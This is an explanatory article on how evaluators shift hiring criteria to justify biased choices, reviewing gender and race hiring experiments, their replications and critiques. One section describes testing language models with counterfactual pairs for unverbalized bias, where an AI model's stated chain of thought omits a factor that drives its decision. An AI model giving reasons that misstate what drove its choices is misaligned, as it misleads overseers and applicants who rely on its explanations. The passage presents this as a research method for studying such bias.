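# Shifting hiring criteria to justify biased choices, in people and in language models

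## What does it mean to shift hiring criteria?

Shifting hiring criteria means changing one's view of what a job requires to favor a candidate one already prefers. Social psychologists have studied this mainly as a way people discriminate. An employer who would never say that a job is for a man can still hire the man by deciding that the job requires whatever qualifications he has. More recently, researchers have begun to look for similar behavior in large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these programs can also rank applicants and give reasons for the ranking.

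Suppose two people apply for a job, and an evaluator scores each of them from 0 to 10 on education and on experience. Candidate A scores 8 on education and 4 on experience, and candidate B scores 4 and 8. The evaluator then decides how much each score counts. With a weight of 0.6 on education and 0.4 on experience, A gets 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4 and B gets 5.6. If the weights are swapped, B wins by 6.4 to 5.6. The evaluator can therefore decide who wins here through the choice of weights, without misjudging any fact about either candidate, and a sensible person could defend either choice.

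If *w* is the weight on education, A's total is 4 + 4*w* and B's is 8 − 4*w*, so A leads whenever *w* is above 0.5. Moving *w* from 0.55 to 0.45 changes the result, and it would be hard to object to so small a change. If B had scored 4 on education and 6 on experience, the evaluator could prefer B only by weighting experience more than twice as heavily as education. If B had scored 7 and 3, A would win by a full point under any weights. Shifting the criteria therefore works only when the candidates have different strengths, and the closer the contest, the smaller the change in weights it requires. In the best-known experiment on the subject, about hiring a police chief, the psychologists Eric Luis Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen gave their applicants opposite strengths.

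In everyday talk, "qualifications" can mean either credentials, which correspond to the scores, or criteria, which correspond to the weights. A *credential* is a strength or weakness that a candidate has, such as a degree or ten years in the trade. A *criterion* is what the evaluator says the job requires, and how much weight it gets. In 2005, Uhlmann and Cohen gave the name *constructed criteria* to criteria that an evaluator sets or changes to fit a preferred candidate's credentials.

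A related term is *casuistry*, an old word for clever but unsound moral reasoning. In *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) use it for giving more acceptable reasons for a choice driven by someone's race or gender. Casuistry overlaps heavily with shifting criteria, since participants in their studies defended their choices by inflating the relative value of whatever qualifications the preferred candidate had. But casuistry is broader, because it covers any way of making a biased choice look respectable. Norton and colleagues argue that people defend these choices to themselves as well as to others.

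### Two kinds of ambiguity

An evaluator can be unsure what a candidate is like, what the job needs, or both. Either kind of uncertainty can allow bias, but the bias affects the evaluation differently in each case.

Evaluators tend to fill the first gap with stereotypes. In *Women at Work*, a review of research on gender bias in employment, Heilman, Caleo and Manzi (2023) describe stereotypes as a shortcut people take when they know little about a person. Evaluators rate women less favorably than men when they have little information about the candidate, or when the information they have is a poor predictor of success in the job. This happens mainly in jobs that people think of as male, where the stereotype of women as warm but not forceful seems to fit badly.

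A classic experiment shows how strongly a stereotype can affect the way people interpret evidence. In *A Hypothesis-Confirming Bias in Labeling Effects*, Darley and Gross (1983) asked Princeton undergraduates to judge the school abilities of Hannah, a nine-year-old in fourth grade. Half of the students in the main groups saw a film that showed her living in a run-down urban neighborhood and described her father as a meat packer. The other half saw her living in a leafy suburb and learned that her father was an attorney. Some students then rated her immediately, while others first watched 12 minutes of her answering test questions. Darley and Gross had scripted her performance to be inconsistent, so she got some hard questions right and some easy ones wrong, and was sometimes attentive and sometimes distracted.

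Students who had seen only the neighborhood mostly placed Hannah near her actual grade. Among those who had also seen the test, the students who thought she was well-off rated her clearly higher in reading, mathematics and general subjects than those who thought she was poor, although everyone had watched the same tape. The first group remembered her getting 94% of the easy questions right, against 79% in the second, and thought the test was harder. One student described her as having "difficulty accepting new information," while another described her "ability to apply what she knows to unfamiliar problems."

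The experiment was small, with 15 students in each main group, and the students who saw no test may have held back partly for show. Darley and Gross had promised anonymity, but they accepted that people who know they are under scrutiny may hide an unflattering inference. That doubt doesn't apply to the gap between the two groups who saw the test. The result also refines the idea that stereotypes matter most when information is scarce. More information made these students more biased, because it was ambiguous and gave them something to cite. Evidence seems to protect a candidate when it clearly bears on the job, not merely when there is more of it.

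The second gap would remain even if the evaluator knew everything about both candidates. In the example of A and B, all four scores are settled, and no further reference or interview would determine whether education should count for 0.6 or 0.4. Heilman and colleagues treat this as a separate form of ambiguity, which arises when evaluators have several pieces of information and no clear rule for combining them. They cite Uhlmann and Cohen's work as evidence that people adjust the weights to justify a biased choice. They also cite a study in which evaluators based their decisions about women, but not about men, on whichever dimension the women had scored relatively poorly on. Conflicting information makes the problem worse, since a candidate who is strong in one respect and weak in another can look good or bad depending on which the evaluator emphasizes.

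In real hiring, the two gaps often occur together. Heilman and colleagues observe that employers filling senior posts look for people who are "charismatic," "courageous" or "resilient." Nobody can say precisely how resilient a candidate is, or how much resilience the post needs, so an evaluator can adjust the score, the weight, or both.

The students who evaluated Hannah also gave some evidence more weight than the rest. When Darley and Gross asked which evidence had been most useful, the students pointed to the parts of the test that matched what they already expected. But they were judging what one child could do, whereas an evaluator with constructed criteria may agree with everyone else about what the candidates can do and disagree only about what the job requires. To distinguish biased judgments of ability from shifted criteria, an experimenter has to ask separately how good each credential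 is and how much it matters.

### Stereotypes, double standards and honest changes of mind

Several other causes can lead to the same hire as constructed criteria. Suppose the fair weights for the job are 0.4 for education and 0.6 for experience, so B should win by 6.4 to 5.6, but the evaluator hires A.

The evaluator may have stereotyped B's abilities. If B is a woman applying for a job on a building site, the evaluator might rate her years of experience a 6 but give a man with the same record an 8. Her total drops to 5.2 and A wins. The evaluator has misjudged a credential, as happened with Hannah, while the weights have stayed the same.

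A second possibility is a double standard, in which the evaluator scores both candidates and weights the scores correctly, but requires a higher total from one group. If men need 5.5 to get the job and women need 6.5, A passes with 5.6 and B fails with 6.4. Monica Biernat and Diane Kobrynowicz studied double standards in 1997 and found that people set *lower* minimum standards for women and for Black applicants, but wanted more evidence before concluding that they had the ability. An applicant from one of these groups could therefore find it easier to make a shortlist but harder to get the job.

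A double standard of this kind is fixed in advance, so the woman faces the higher standard whether her strength is education or experience. Constructed criteria depend instead on what the preferred candidate has. An evaluator who wants A will decide that the job needs experience if A has more experience, and education if A has more education. An experiment can test for this by swapping the two candidates' credentials for some of the evaluators. If evaluators say education matters more when the man has it than when the woman does, neither a general belief in education nor a fixed higher standard for women can explain the difference.

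An honest change of mind is the hardest case to distinguish from a biased shift in criteria, because people do learn about a job by meeting the applicants. An evaluator who had planned to put education first may talk to B, realize that the new hire will have to run a site alone from the first week, and decide that experience matters more. This change favors B, but it need not be biased. The test is whether the evaluator would have made the same change if A and B had swapped credentials. One decision can't settle that, because the evaluator sees only one version of the candidates. But if many evaluators are each randomly assigned a version, honest changes of mind should be about as common in one version as in the other. A consistent tilt toward men's credentials, or toward white applicants' credentials, is then evidence of bias in the group as a whole, though it doesn't prove that any particular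 evaluator was biased.

### What each method can observe

Most of the evidence about people comes from two kinds of study. In one, the laboratory experiment, participants act as evaluators. The researchers write the applications, randomly vary a detail such as the candidate's gender, and ask participants how strong each credential is, how important it is for the job, and whom they would hire. This method can record stated criteria, but participants know they are being asked. According to IZA World of Labor's *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups*, a survey of hiring experiments for policymakers, controlled studies in which recruiters rate invented résumés are useful for finding the mechanisms behind discrimination but prone to social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. The weights participants state may also differ from the weights they use.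 For example, a participant may say that education counts for 0.6 but choose as if it counted for 0.3.

The other method is the audit study, a field experiment that sends real employers matched applications differing in one detail, such as the name. Gaddis (2017), in *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences*, explains that researchers turn to it mainly when surveys and interviews would invite socially desirable answers. The employers don't know that they are in an experiment, so they have no reason to perform for the researcher. (Some economists keep the word "audit" for studies that send actors to interviews, and call the written version a correspondence test.)

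In a Swedish study described in IZA World of Labor's *Correspondence testing studies*, researchers answered each of 1,552 job advertisements with two equivalent applications, one from "Erik Johansson" and one from "Mohammed Said." Two versions of an application that differ only in the detail being tested are called a *counterfactual pair*. Employers invited neither applicant in 1,030 cases, both in 239, only Erik in 217, and only Mohammed in 66. The last two groups, 283 cases in total, are *flipped decisions*, meaning that the employer decided differently on the two applications in a pair. Employers invited Erik 29% of the time and Mohammed 20%.

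The 66 cases show why a single flipped decision is weak evidence of bias. All of those recruiters belonged to the Swedish majority, and a preference for minority applicants probably doesn't explain most of their choices. A recruiter may have overlooked one of the two emails. IZA World of Labor concludes that such data should not be the only evidence against a particular firm in court. But such chance events affect both names equally, so the imbalance between 217 and 66 still measures discrimination across the employers as a group.

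An audit study measures only outcomes. If a recruiter passes over Mohammed Said, researchers can't tell whether the recruiter disliked the idea of hiring him, guessed that his Swedish was poor, or decided that the job needed something his application lacked. The standard design also limits what researchers can learn about constructed criteria, because the two applications have equivalent credentials and the recruiter can't favor one by giving more weight to its particular strengths. Some researchers therefore vary years of experience at random along with the name, which lets them estimate how much an extra year raises the chance of a callback. If an extra year raised Erik's chances more than Mohammed's, that would suggest that employers weight experience differently for each, but it would not show how they justified their decisions to themselves.

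Studies of language models can collect both kinds of evidence at once. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this text the model's *chain of thought*. A model choosing between A and B might write that the post involves unsupervised work, that experience should therefore count for more, and that B is the better choice. A recruiter's written justification looks much the same. Both are *stated reasons*, grounds offered for a decision, whether or not they influenced it. Researchers can give a model each half of a counterfactual pair in a separate session, so that it has no memory of the other half, and then compare both the decisions and the reasons. This lets them look for what some call unverbalized bias, a factor that measurably shifts a model's decisions but that its reasoning rarely cites. Unlike a recruiter, who often writes the justification after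 deciding, a model produces its answer from text that already includes its chain of thought, so the reasons at least have the opportunity to affect the decision.

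## Do evaluators redefine merit to suit the man or woman they prefer?

In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Uhlmann and Cohen reported that students evaluating applicants for police chief rated education as more important to the job when a male applicant had it than when he lacked it. They did not do the same for a female applicant. Fifteen years later, Uhlmann and different colleagues repeated the study with a much larger sample. The effect did not appear, and male evaluators slightly preferred the woman. The original result is therefore weak evidence about how people treat men and women today, though the replication doesn't show that people never change criteria to suit someone they favor.

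### The police chief experiment

Uhlmann and Cohen asked 73 students to evaluate an applicant for police chief. The applicant was either a man or a woman, and either streetwise or educated. The streetwise applicant was tough and knew life on the beat but had little formal schooling, while the educated applicant had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Each student saw only one of the four versions, so nobody compared a man directly with a woman.

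The students first rated how strong the applicant was on each trait. They then rated how important each trait was to success as a police chief. Last, they said whether the applicant should get the job.

They gave the man and the woman similar ratings for the same credentials. The difference came in the importance ratings for the educated traits:

| Applicant | Importance when the applicant had the educated traits | Importance when the applicant lacked them | Difference |
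|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 8.27 | 7.07 | +1.20 |
| Woman | 7.51 | 8.01 | −0.50 |

The students considered education more important for the job when a male applicant had it than when he had little. They didn't adjust their criteria in a female applicant's favor, and if anything they valued education slightly more when she lacked it.

Similarly, the students rated being family-oriented as more important when the male applicant had this quality than when he did not. The woman gained no comparable advantage from it. This result is surprising because people usually associate devotion to family with women, and few would call it a requirement for running a police force.

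In the hiring ratings, the male students favored the male applicant, while the female students showed no clear preference. Uhlmann and Cohen reported that the students who shifted their criteria most in the man's favor tended to consider themselves more objective.

### Why they varied both gender and credentials

Swapping the applicants' credentials helps distinguish a shift in criteria from a general belief about what the job needs. Students rated the importance of education at 7.67 on average across both versions of the man and 7.76 across both versions of the woman, so they didn't think it mattered more for one gender. Averaged across gender, their ratings were 7.89 when the applicant had the education and 7.54 when the applicant lacked it, which is also a small difference. The large effect appears only in the combination of gender and credentials. A student with a fixed belief that police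 work calls for masculine toughness would rate education the same way whoever applied, and so would one who held women to a higher standard.

Stereotyping is harder to rule out. If the students had thought that a streetwise woman was less tough than a streetwise man, they should have rated her lower on toughness. They did not, which is evidence against stereotyping. However, with about 36 students rating each gender, a difference in credential ratings would have to be nearly half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around their average) to reach statistical significance. A smaller stereotype could easily have gone unnoticed. Biernat's research on shifting standards raises a further difficulty, because people may judge a woman's toughness against that of other women. An 8 for toughness could then mean "tough" to one student and "tough for a woman" to another,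 so equal ratings could hide a stereotype.

### The women's studies experiment

If the students simply favored men, the same thing should happen for any job. Uhlmann and Cohen tested this in a second experiment, using a job that people associate with women. A new group of 112 students evaluated a man or a woman applying to be a professor of women's studies. The applicant again had one of two contrasting sets of credentials.

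This time the students shifted the criteria in the woman's favor. They gave more weight to a type of credential when the woman had it than when she lacked it, but did not do the same for the man.

The reversal shows that a general preference for men can't account for both experiments. It also makes it unlikely that the students treated one gender's credentials as more impressive regardless of the job. Uhlmann and Cohen concluded that people match applicants to jobs by gender stereotype, then decide that the job needs whatever the matching applicant has. If so, shifting criteria can hurt men as well as women, depending on the job.

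### How strong was the original evidence?

In each experiment, Uhlmann and Cohen grouped the traits into two main indices, and only one changed. In the police chief study, the students changed how important they rated the educated traits, but not the streetwise ones. This is a problem for the theory, which predicts that evaluators will value being streetwise more when the man is streetwise. Perhaps everyone agrees that a police chief needs to be tough, whereas the value of a degree is more open to debate. That would fit the idea that evaluators exploit ambiguity, but it is an explanation after the fact.

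Measuring two indices also makes it more likely that at least one will show a significant result by chance. Psychologists usually call a result significant if its *p value* is below .05, meaning that a result at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. With two independent indices and no real effect, the probability that at least one passes this test is 1 − 0.95², or almost 10%. Adding the family-oriented rating as a third independent measure would raise it to 14%.

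However, both experiments produced results in the predicted direction. If the researchers had settled every detail of the analysis before they saw the data, the probability of at least one false positive in that direction would be about 5% per experiment, and both experiments would succeed by luck only about once in 400 attempts. But psychologists rarely registered their plans in advance in 2005, and small choices, such as which traits to group into an index, can raise the rate of false positives considerably.

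The sample sizes are a more serious concern. If the 73 students were split evenly, there were about 18 for each version of the application. The effect being tested is the difference between the man's gap and the woman's gap, which was 1.20 − (−0.50) = 1.70 points. With 18 students per version, its standard error is about 0.47 standard deviations, so the observed difference must be at least 0.93 standard deviations to be significant. The experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect only if the true difference were at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which would be very large for social psychology. The second experiment, with about 28 students per version, could detect somewhat smaller effects.

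Small studies like these tend to overestimate effects, because if the true effect is modest, only samples that overstate it will reach significance. Several of the p values in the two experiments were close to .05. When a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, about three quarters of its significant results should have p values below .01. A cluster just under .05 suggests that the experiments were too small to detect the effects reliably, or that some of the effects weren't real.

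Dividing the students by their own gender made the groups even smaller, with around nine students of each gender per version. A difference between male and female students in how far they shifted the criteria would have to be about 2.6 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being detected, so it isn't surprising that some of the interactions with participant gender were not significant. The hiring ratings suggest that the preference for the man came mainly from male students, but the two experiments can't establish whether men and women construct criteria differently.

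The study still influenced practice. In April 2012, when no large replication existed, the University of California's *empirically based search practices*, a roundtable presentation, explained the police chief design step by step as a lesson for academic hiring.

### Could the students have been learning about the job?

The results could also be explained without any preference for either applicant. Most students know little about what a police chief does, so they may treat an applicant as a clue to what the job involves, reasoning that someone who applies to be a police chief probably resembles people who become one.

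A student who thinks of police chiefs as men would treat a male applicant as better evidence of what the job requires than a female applicant, who seems less typical. If the man is educated, the student would infer that police chiefs usually are and that the job requires education, and if he isn't, the student would infer the opposite. The student would then rate whatever qualifications the man has as more important, even without wanting him hired.

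The women's studies experiment is consistent with this reading, because a woman is the more typical applicant for that job and her credentials would be the better clue to the criteria. The students rated the importance of each trait before they gave a hiring rating, so they weren't defending a decision they had already announced, but that order fits either explanation. They may have formed a preference while reading the application and adjusted the criteria to fit it, or they may have learned the criteria from the applicant and then preferred the person who met them.

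One detail favors Uhlmann and Cohen's interpretation. The students rated the importance of education 0.60 points above its midpoint when the man had it and 0.60 below when he didn't, as they would if they were learning from him. When the woman had it, they rated it half a point lower, as if they were setting the criteria against her. If she were merely a weaker clue, her credentials should have moved the ratings slightly in the same direction as his, or not at all. But with a standard deviation of 1.5 to 1.8 points, the standard error of that half-point drop would be 0.5 to 0.6, so it could easily be noise.

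In Uhlmann and Cohen's third experiment, the bias disappeared when participants committed to their criteria before learning the applicant's gender. This result is expected whether people bend their criteria to suit an applicant or infer them from the applicant, because committing first prevents both.

The distinction matters less to applicants than to psychologists, because either kind of evaluator gives an educated woman less credit for her education than a man would get. But the two explanations suggest different remedies. An evaluator who is learning what the job requires from the applicants needs a good job description, while one who is looking for an excuse may use even a good description to justify a biased choice.

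### The 2020 replication

*Creative destruction in science* (Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, 2020) reports the most important test of the police chief finding. The team called it a semi-independent replication because Uhlmann was a co-author. His involvement makes it hard to blame the outcome on hostility to the theory or ignorance of the method. The team registered its predictions in advance and published its materials, data and code.

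They combined the police chief study with materials from a 2007 experiment, also by Uhlmann and Cohen, in which making people feel objective led them to rely more on sexist beliefs. They also added new conditions so that several theories would make conflicting predictions:

- *Motivated discrimination*, Uhlmann and Cohen's original theory, predicted that evaluators would prefer men for a male-typed job and shift the criteria to suit them.
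- *Cognitive assimilation* predicted that evaluators would also prefer men, but because they saw the male applicant's traits in a better light. The criteria would stay put.
- *Motivated liberalism* predicted that people who reject sexism would favor women, and would shift the criteria to suit them.
- *Study savviness* predicted that people who know how psychology experiments work would favor women so as not to look sexist.

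Some participants received a self-threat, which challenged their sense of who they are. Others received a self-affirmation, which supported an identity they value. If evaluators shift criteria to protect a flattering view of themselves, a threat should increase the bias and an affirmation should reduce it. If the bias is purely cognitive, neither should affect it.

None of the original effects replicated, and several reversed. Tierney and colleagues found that the applicant's gender had no overall effect on the hiring criteria or on ratings of the applicant's traits. Male evaluators favored the woman, especially when the researchers had made them feel objective, while female evaluators had no consistent preference. Some analyses found that female evaluators discriminated against the female applicant, as the earlier papers had described, but this result disappeared under other methods. Participants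 who saw themselves as highly objective constructed criteria that favored women, the opposite of the 2005 result.

The preference itself was small. On average, male evaluators rated the woman 0.128 standard deviations higher than the man, so a randomly chosen rating of the woman would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the man about 54% of the time. Female evaluators rated the man 0.018 standard deviations higher, which is practically no difference.

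The researchers had also asked 194 scientists to predict the results, and 184 of them expected male evaluators to discriminate against the woman. On average they forecast a preference of 0.357 standard deviations for the man. Their forecast for female evaluators, a weaker preference of 0.110, was more accurate. The scientists' accuracy didn't depend on their own beliefs about gender, so the error doesn't seem to have been limited to people with one ideology.

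Tierney and colleagues thought study savviness best explained the results, followed by motivated liberalism. Participants who had taken part in a similar study before, or who strongly rejected sexist beliefs, tended to favor the woman. The researchers leaned toward savviness because men were the ones who favored her, and men are more likely than women to say they fear appearing sexist but less likely to support feminism or the #MeToo movement.

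The savviness theory is a reasonable guess, but some of its important predictions were wrong. It predicted that neither making people feel objective nor threatening their self-image would have an effect, but both changed how men treated the female applicant. After the threat, men stopped favoring her, though they didn't favor the man instead. The researchers suggest that men may overcorrect for fear of looking sexist until a threat to their self-image triggers more defensive motives, but they call this idea highly speculative. The threat result is the only part of the study that gives the original theory any support, and it concerns evaluations of the applicants, not the criteria.

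#### Was the original result false, or did people change?

The replication can't show whether the original result was a false positive, which its small samples could have produced, or whether the results differ because attitudes changed in the 15 years between the studies, as they did. Other recent hiring experiments also find preferences for women. *More Evidence of Biases Against Men than Against Women in Faculty Hiring*, a post on the newsletter Unsafe Science, lists a Nordic survey experiment with 775 participants in which women's CVs got higher ratings for competence and hireability. It also cites a study by Henningsen, Horvath and Jonas in which 481 evaluators rated a female applicant for a professorship as more hireable than a male one. The post collects evidence for one side of a dispute, so it doesn't show how common such results are, but these studies make the 2020 result look less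 like a fluke.

Research outside the laboratory also suggests a change. Schaerer and colleagues (2023), whom the newsletter quotes in *No Evidence for Workplace Sex Discrimination*, concluded that "at least some societies have clearly moved closer to equal treatment" of applicants for many jobs. The debate continues, and Ceci and Williams (2026) complain in *Organized Dogmatism Controls the Message about Gender Bias in the Academy* that leading science media still widely cite the claim of bias against hiring women faculty, and that researchers who challenge it face attacks.

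If people have changed, the theory of constructed criteria could survive in a modified form. The theory is that evaluators fit the criteria to the person they prefer, and it is a separate assumption that they prefer a man. When that preference disappears, an experiment no longer tests the rest of the theory. The participants who saw themselves as objective and shifted the criteria toward the woman would then be evidence for the same mechanism working in her favor. However, the theory becomes much harder to refute if supporters can count a shift toward either gender as support. To test it properly, researchers would have to first measure whom each evaluator prefers, then predict which way the criteria will move. Tierney and colleagues did not repeat the women's studies experiment, so they did not test whether people still favor women for a job associated with women.

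Another part of their article suggests that people do adjust their standards, though perhaps not to get what they want. They reanalyzed an experiment by their co-author Charles Ebersole, in which parents and people who planned to have children read about studies that compared home care with day care, used different methods, and reached opposite conclusions. Participants who had not committed to a standard beforehand tended to reject the method of whichever study contradicted their beliefs.

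Some of these participants believed that home care was better for children but used day care or expected to, so they had reason to hope they were wrong. An earlier study co-authored by Uhlmann found that such people favored whichever method supported day care, but in the larger experiment they favored the method that supported what they already believed. If evaluators in hiring behave the same way, they may be fitting the criteria to the person they expect to succeed, whether or not they want that person to get the job. This fits the idea that students learn about the job from a typical applicant better than the idea that they are making excuses for a favorite.

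### Do experiments like these tell us about real hiring?

Even a result that replicated perfectly might not explain why most police chiefs are men. In *What can experimental studies of bias tell us about real-world group disparities?*, Cesario (2022) argues that social psychologists should stop using the usual kind of bias experiment to explain real disparities. In these experiments, people who differ only in race or gender get different treatment, often from untrained participants making simplified decisions. He argues that researchers routinely conclude from such results that the same bias causes differences between groups in the real world. His main examples are police shootings, implicit bias and school discipline, but the police chief study has the same basic form.

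His first objection is that experiments leave out information that real decision-makers have. An actual search for a police chief involves interviews, references and a long public record. The applicant's gender may have little or no influence on evaluators who have this material, while participants who have only a short description may rely on gender because they have nothing better.

This objection works well against stereotyped judgments of ability, but less well against constructed criteria, because no reference can settle how much a credential should count. In the police chief study, the students largely agreed about the applicant's credentials but still changed the criteria. Extra information doesn't always reduce bias in judgments of ability either. Cesario cites Darley and Gross among the evidence that social categories have little effect when information is unambiguous. But the students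 who watched Hannah's test performance, which was mixed as real applications often are, were more biased than those who knew only her background.

The objection is stronger if the students were inferring what the job required. A city council that has employed several police chiefs has less need to learn the requirements from an applicant, so an effect that depends on not knowing the job may disappear among the people who make the appointment.

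Cesario also argues that researchers neglect other causes of unequal outcomes, above all differences between the groups in interests, abilities and behavior. Suppose that 10 of 100 equally qualified applicants for police chief posts are women. Fair evaluators would give women 10% of the posts. If bias halved each woman's chance relative to a man's, women would get about 5%. Removing the bias would close only a small part of the gap between 5% and 50%, much less than someone who blamed the whole gap on evaluators would expect. But the bias would still have roughly halved the chances of the women who applied, which is a serious injustice to them even though it explains little of the disparity.

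His last objection is that researchers rarely check whether the conditions that produce bias in an experiment also exist in real decisions. To construct criteria that favor a preferred candidate, an evaluator needs a close contest between candidates with different strengths, as in the example of A and B, and the freedom to decide what matters. Uhlmann and Cohen guaranteed this freedom by asking students to say what the job required. A council that has already published a scoring scheme has much less freedom. No version of the police chief study can show how often real employers meet these conditions.

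To show how psychologists overreach, Cesario uses a 2012 study by Moss-Racusin and colleagues. They reported that science faculty of both genders were biased against a female undergraduate, and presented this as evidence about the causes of gender disparity in academic science. *More Evidence of Biases Against Men than Against Women in Faculty Hiring*, by Honeycutt, Lewis, Careem and Jussim, later repeated the study in three experiments with more than 1,100 faculty members and found a bias in favor of hiring women. The original result did not replicate even though the participants were working academics rather than students playing the part of an employer.

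Cesario doesn't deny that bias exists, and he accepts that experiments can reveal how stereotyping works. He limits his argument to whether bias in a particular decision causes unequal results from that same decision. Bias at an earlier stage could still matter, though he wants better evidence for it than more experiments of the same kind. Constructed criteria could introduce bias at that earlier stage, because employers often settle the criteria before they formally choose anyone. If a committee wrote a job description around a favorite and then applied it fairly to every applicant, a study of the final decision alone would find no bias.

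Cesario's objections mostly concern how experiments overstate bias, but the 2020 replication points to one way they can understate it. If men favored the female applicant because they guessed what the researchers were studying, their ratings are weak evidence of what they would do when nobody was watching.

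## Does it also happen with race, in college admissions, and between direct rivals?

Experiments have found similar behavior in all three settings, but only some measured what evaluators thought the job or college place required. Norton and colleagues found casuistry, or shifting criteria to justify biased choices, in both hiring and admissions decisions. For race, the evidence that evaluators discriminated is clearer than the evidence of how they did it. *Aversive Racism and Selection Decisions* (Dovidio and Gaertner, 2000) found that white students recommended a Black candidate less often than an equally qualified white one when the qualifications were middling, but it didn't ask the students which qualifications mattered.

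### Choosing between two rivals

Each student in the police chief experiment rated only one applicant, whereas employers usually have to choose between rivals.

Norton and colleagues ran six studies of such choices, about jobs or college places, with candidates who differed in gender or race. In one study, participants chose between a man and a woman for a job at a construction company. One candidate had more education and the other more experience, and the researchers varied which of them was the man. Participants tended to prefer the man and to treat whichever qualification he was stronger in as more important.

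Swapping the candidates' credentials can show whether the choices are biased. Suppose 100 evaluators see an educated man and an experienced woman, and another 100 see an experienced man and an educated woman. If 65 in each group choose the man, then 65 choose the educated candidate in the first group but only 35 do in the second. Random assignment should give both groups similar views on education, so apart from chance, gender must have decided the choice for at least 30 in every 100 evaluators. The first group's results alone would not show this, because the 65 who chose the man could have done so because they valued education.

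The reasons people give are weaker evidence. Someone who picks the more experienced candidate will usually name experience as the reason, whatever the real cause, so if the choices change with the swap, the reasons will change almost automatically. This pattern is enough to show casuistry, but it doesn't show that people changed their view of the job before they chose. Uhlmann and Cohen came closer, because they asked how important each trait was before asking for a hiring rating.

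Norton and colleagues studied people who favored their own group and people who favored another group, and found that both inflated the preferred candidate's qualifications. A man could therefore shift his criteria to justify hiring either a man or a woman. A white admissions officer who wanted to admit more Black students could emphasize grades for one applicant and difficult courses for the next. The finding makes it less puzzling that men favored the female applicant in the 2020 police chief replication.

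### Prejudice that needs an excuse

Research on race has its own theory of when evaluators discriminate, based on *aversive racism*. This is bias in people who sincerely believe in equality and think of themselves as unprejudiced, but who also have negative feelings about Black people that they don't recognize or don't want to admit to themselves. *Understanding and Addressing Racial Bias* (Dovidio, Kawakami and colleagues, 2004) describes these feelings as discomfort, unease, disgust or sometimes fear, rather than open hatred. The name refers both to their aversion to Black people and to their aversion to the thought that they might be prejudiced.

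The theory predicts that they will treat Black and white people alike when discrimination would be obvious, but discriminate when they can attribute the decision to something other than race. *On the Nature of Contemporary Prejudice* (Dovidio, Pearson and colleagues, 2008) describes a 1977 experiment in which Gaertner and Dovidio tested this with a staged emergency. White participants who thought they were the only witness helped Black and white victims equally often, more than 85% of the time. When they believed others had witnessed it too, they helped 75% of white victims but only 37.5% of Black victims. The other witnesses gave them an excuse not to help, and they used it more often when the victim was Black.

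In a later experiment on the death penalty, the excuse was different: a Black juror's vote. White students read about a man who had murdered a police officer, then watched other jurors vote for a death sentence. Students who scored low on a prejudice questionnaire recommended death most strongly when the defendant was Black and one of those jurors was too. Dovidio and colleagues argue that the Black juror's vote let these students recommend death without seeming racist.

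These experiments support the prediction about excuses better than the claim that the bias is unconscious. Someone who knew they were prejudiced and wanted to hide it would also discriminate mainly when an innocent explanation was available. In hiring, a candidate's mixed record can provide one.

### Hiring decisions ten years apart

Dovidio and Gaertner tested the theory on 194 white students at a college in the northeastern United States, 112 of them in the 1988–1989 academic year and 82 in 1998–1999. Each student read excerpts from an interview with one male candidate for a job advising other students as a peer counselor. The candidate was either Black or white, and his qualifications were strong, ambiguous or weak.

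The strong candidate had been co-captain of his school's swim team and a member of its disciplinary board, and called himself "sensitive, intelligent, and relaxed." If a student came to him about her pregnancy, he would explain her options and give her the health center's number. The ambiguous candidate had also led the swim team, but he described himself as emotional rather than relaxed, and would give her the number without explaining the options. The weak candidate would tell her that the matter was too personal and that she should talk to her parents.

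The students said whether they would recommend the candidate, and how strongly on a scale from 1 to 10. These are the results for both periods together:

| Qualifications | Recommended if Black | Recommended if white | Average strength if Black | Average strength if white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 91% | 85% | 7.18 | 6.52 |
| Ambiguous | 45% | 76% | 4.82 | 5.91 |
| Weak | 13% | 6% | 3.50 | 2.81 |

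Race made a large difference only for the ambiguous candidate. The students rated him 0.61 points below the strong candidate when he was white, but 2.36 points below when he was Black, which was just 1.32 points above the weak candidate. Dovidio and Gaertner suggest that white students gave the white candidate the benefit of the doubt.

The pattern was similar in both periods, although the students' average score on a short prejudice questionnaire fell from 1.84 to 1.54 (the minimum was 1). Dovidio and Gaertner take this as evidence that subtle discrimination can persist while openly expressed prejudice declines. However, only about 33 students evaluated each version of the ambiguous candidate, so the gap between 45% and 76% is a difference of about ten people. The predicted pattern was statistically significant in the second period (p = .024) but not in the first (p = .083).

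The researchers also signaled race through club membership, which is a problem because some students may have responded to the clubs as well as to the candidate's race. The Black candidate belonged to the Black Student Union, while the white candidate belonged to a fraternity, a type of club that was almost entirely white on that campus. The clubs can't easily explain why the difference appeared only when qualifications were ambiguous, unless students paid more attention to clubs when the rest of the application was inconclusive.

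#### Did the students change the criteria?

The students rated the Black and white candidates as equally qualified, so they didn't seem to be misjudging the credentials. Dovidio and Gaertner conclude that race affected how students weighed the qualifications when making recommendations. This is consistent with constructed criteria, but the experiment didn't measure what the students thought a peer counselor needed. Also, the police chief applicants had clear opposing strengths, while the ambiguous candidate was mostly a less impressive version of the strong one, so the students had little opportunity to favor or reject him by changing how much each qualification counted.

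A double standard could produce the same yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a strong candidate is worth 7 points, an ambiguous one 5.5 and a weak one 3, and students require 5 points from a white candidate but 6 from a Black one. The strong candidate passes and the weak one fails regardless of race, but the ambiguous one passes only if white.

The strength ratings rule out a simple bias in which students deduct the same amount from every Black candidate. The strong and weak candidates received slightly higher ratings when they were Black, although neither difference was significant. But the ratings don't rule out a double standard, because students who had decided against a candidate would naturally say they recommended him less strongly.

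#### When strong candidates also face bias

Earlier studies disagree about which Black applicants face the most discrimination. Levin, in *Social Psychological Evidence on Race and Racism*, describes a hiring study by Dovidio in which white evaluators treated Black and white applicants alike when the information about them was all positive or all negative, but favored white applicants when it was mixed. In a 1982 study of college admissions by Kline and Dovidio, however, discrimination was greatest against highly qualified Black applicants. White participants rated them very favorably, but rated equally qualified white applicants even higher. The gap was wider on questions that were less related to the information in the application.

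The last detail could reconcile the studies. Even when an applicant is excellent on paper, there is room for doubt about qualities that grades don't measure, such as character, and an evaluator can be biased in judging those.

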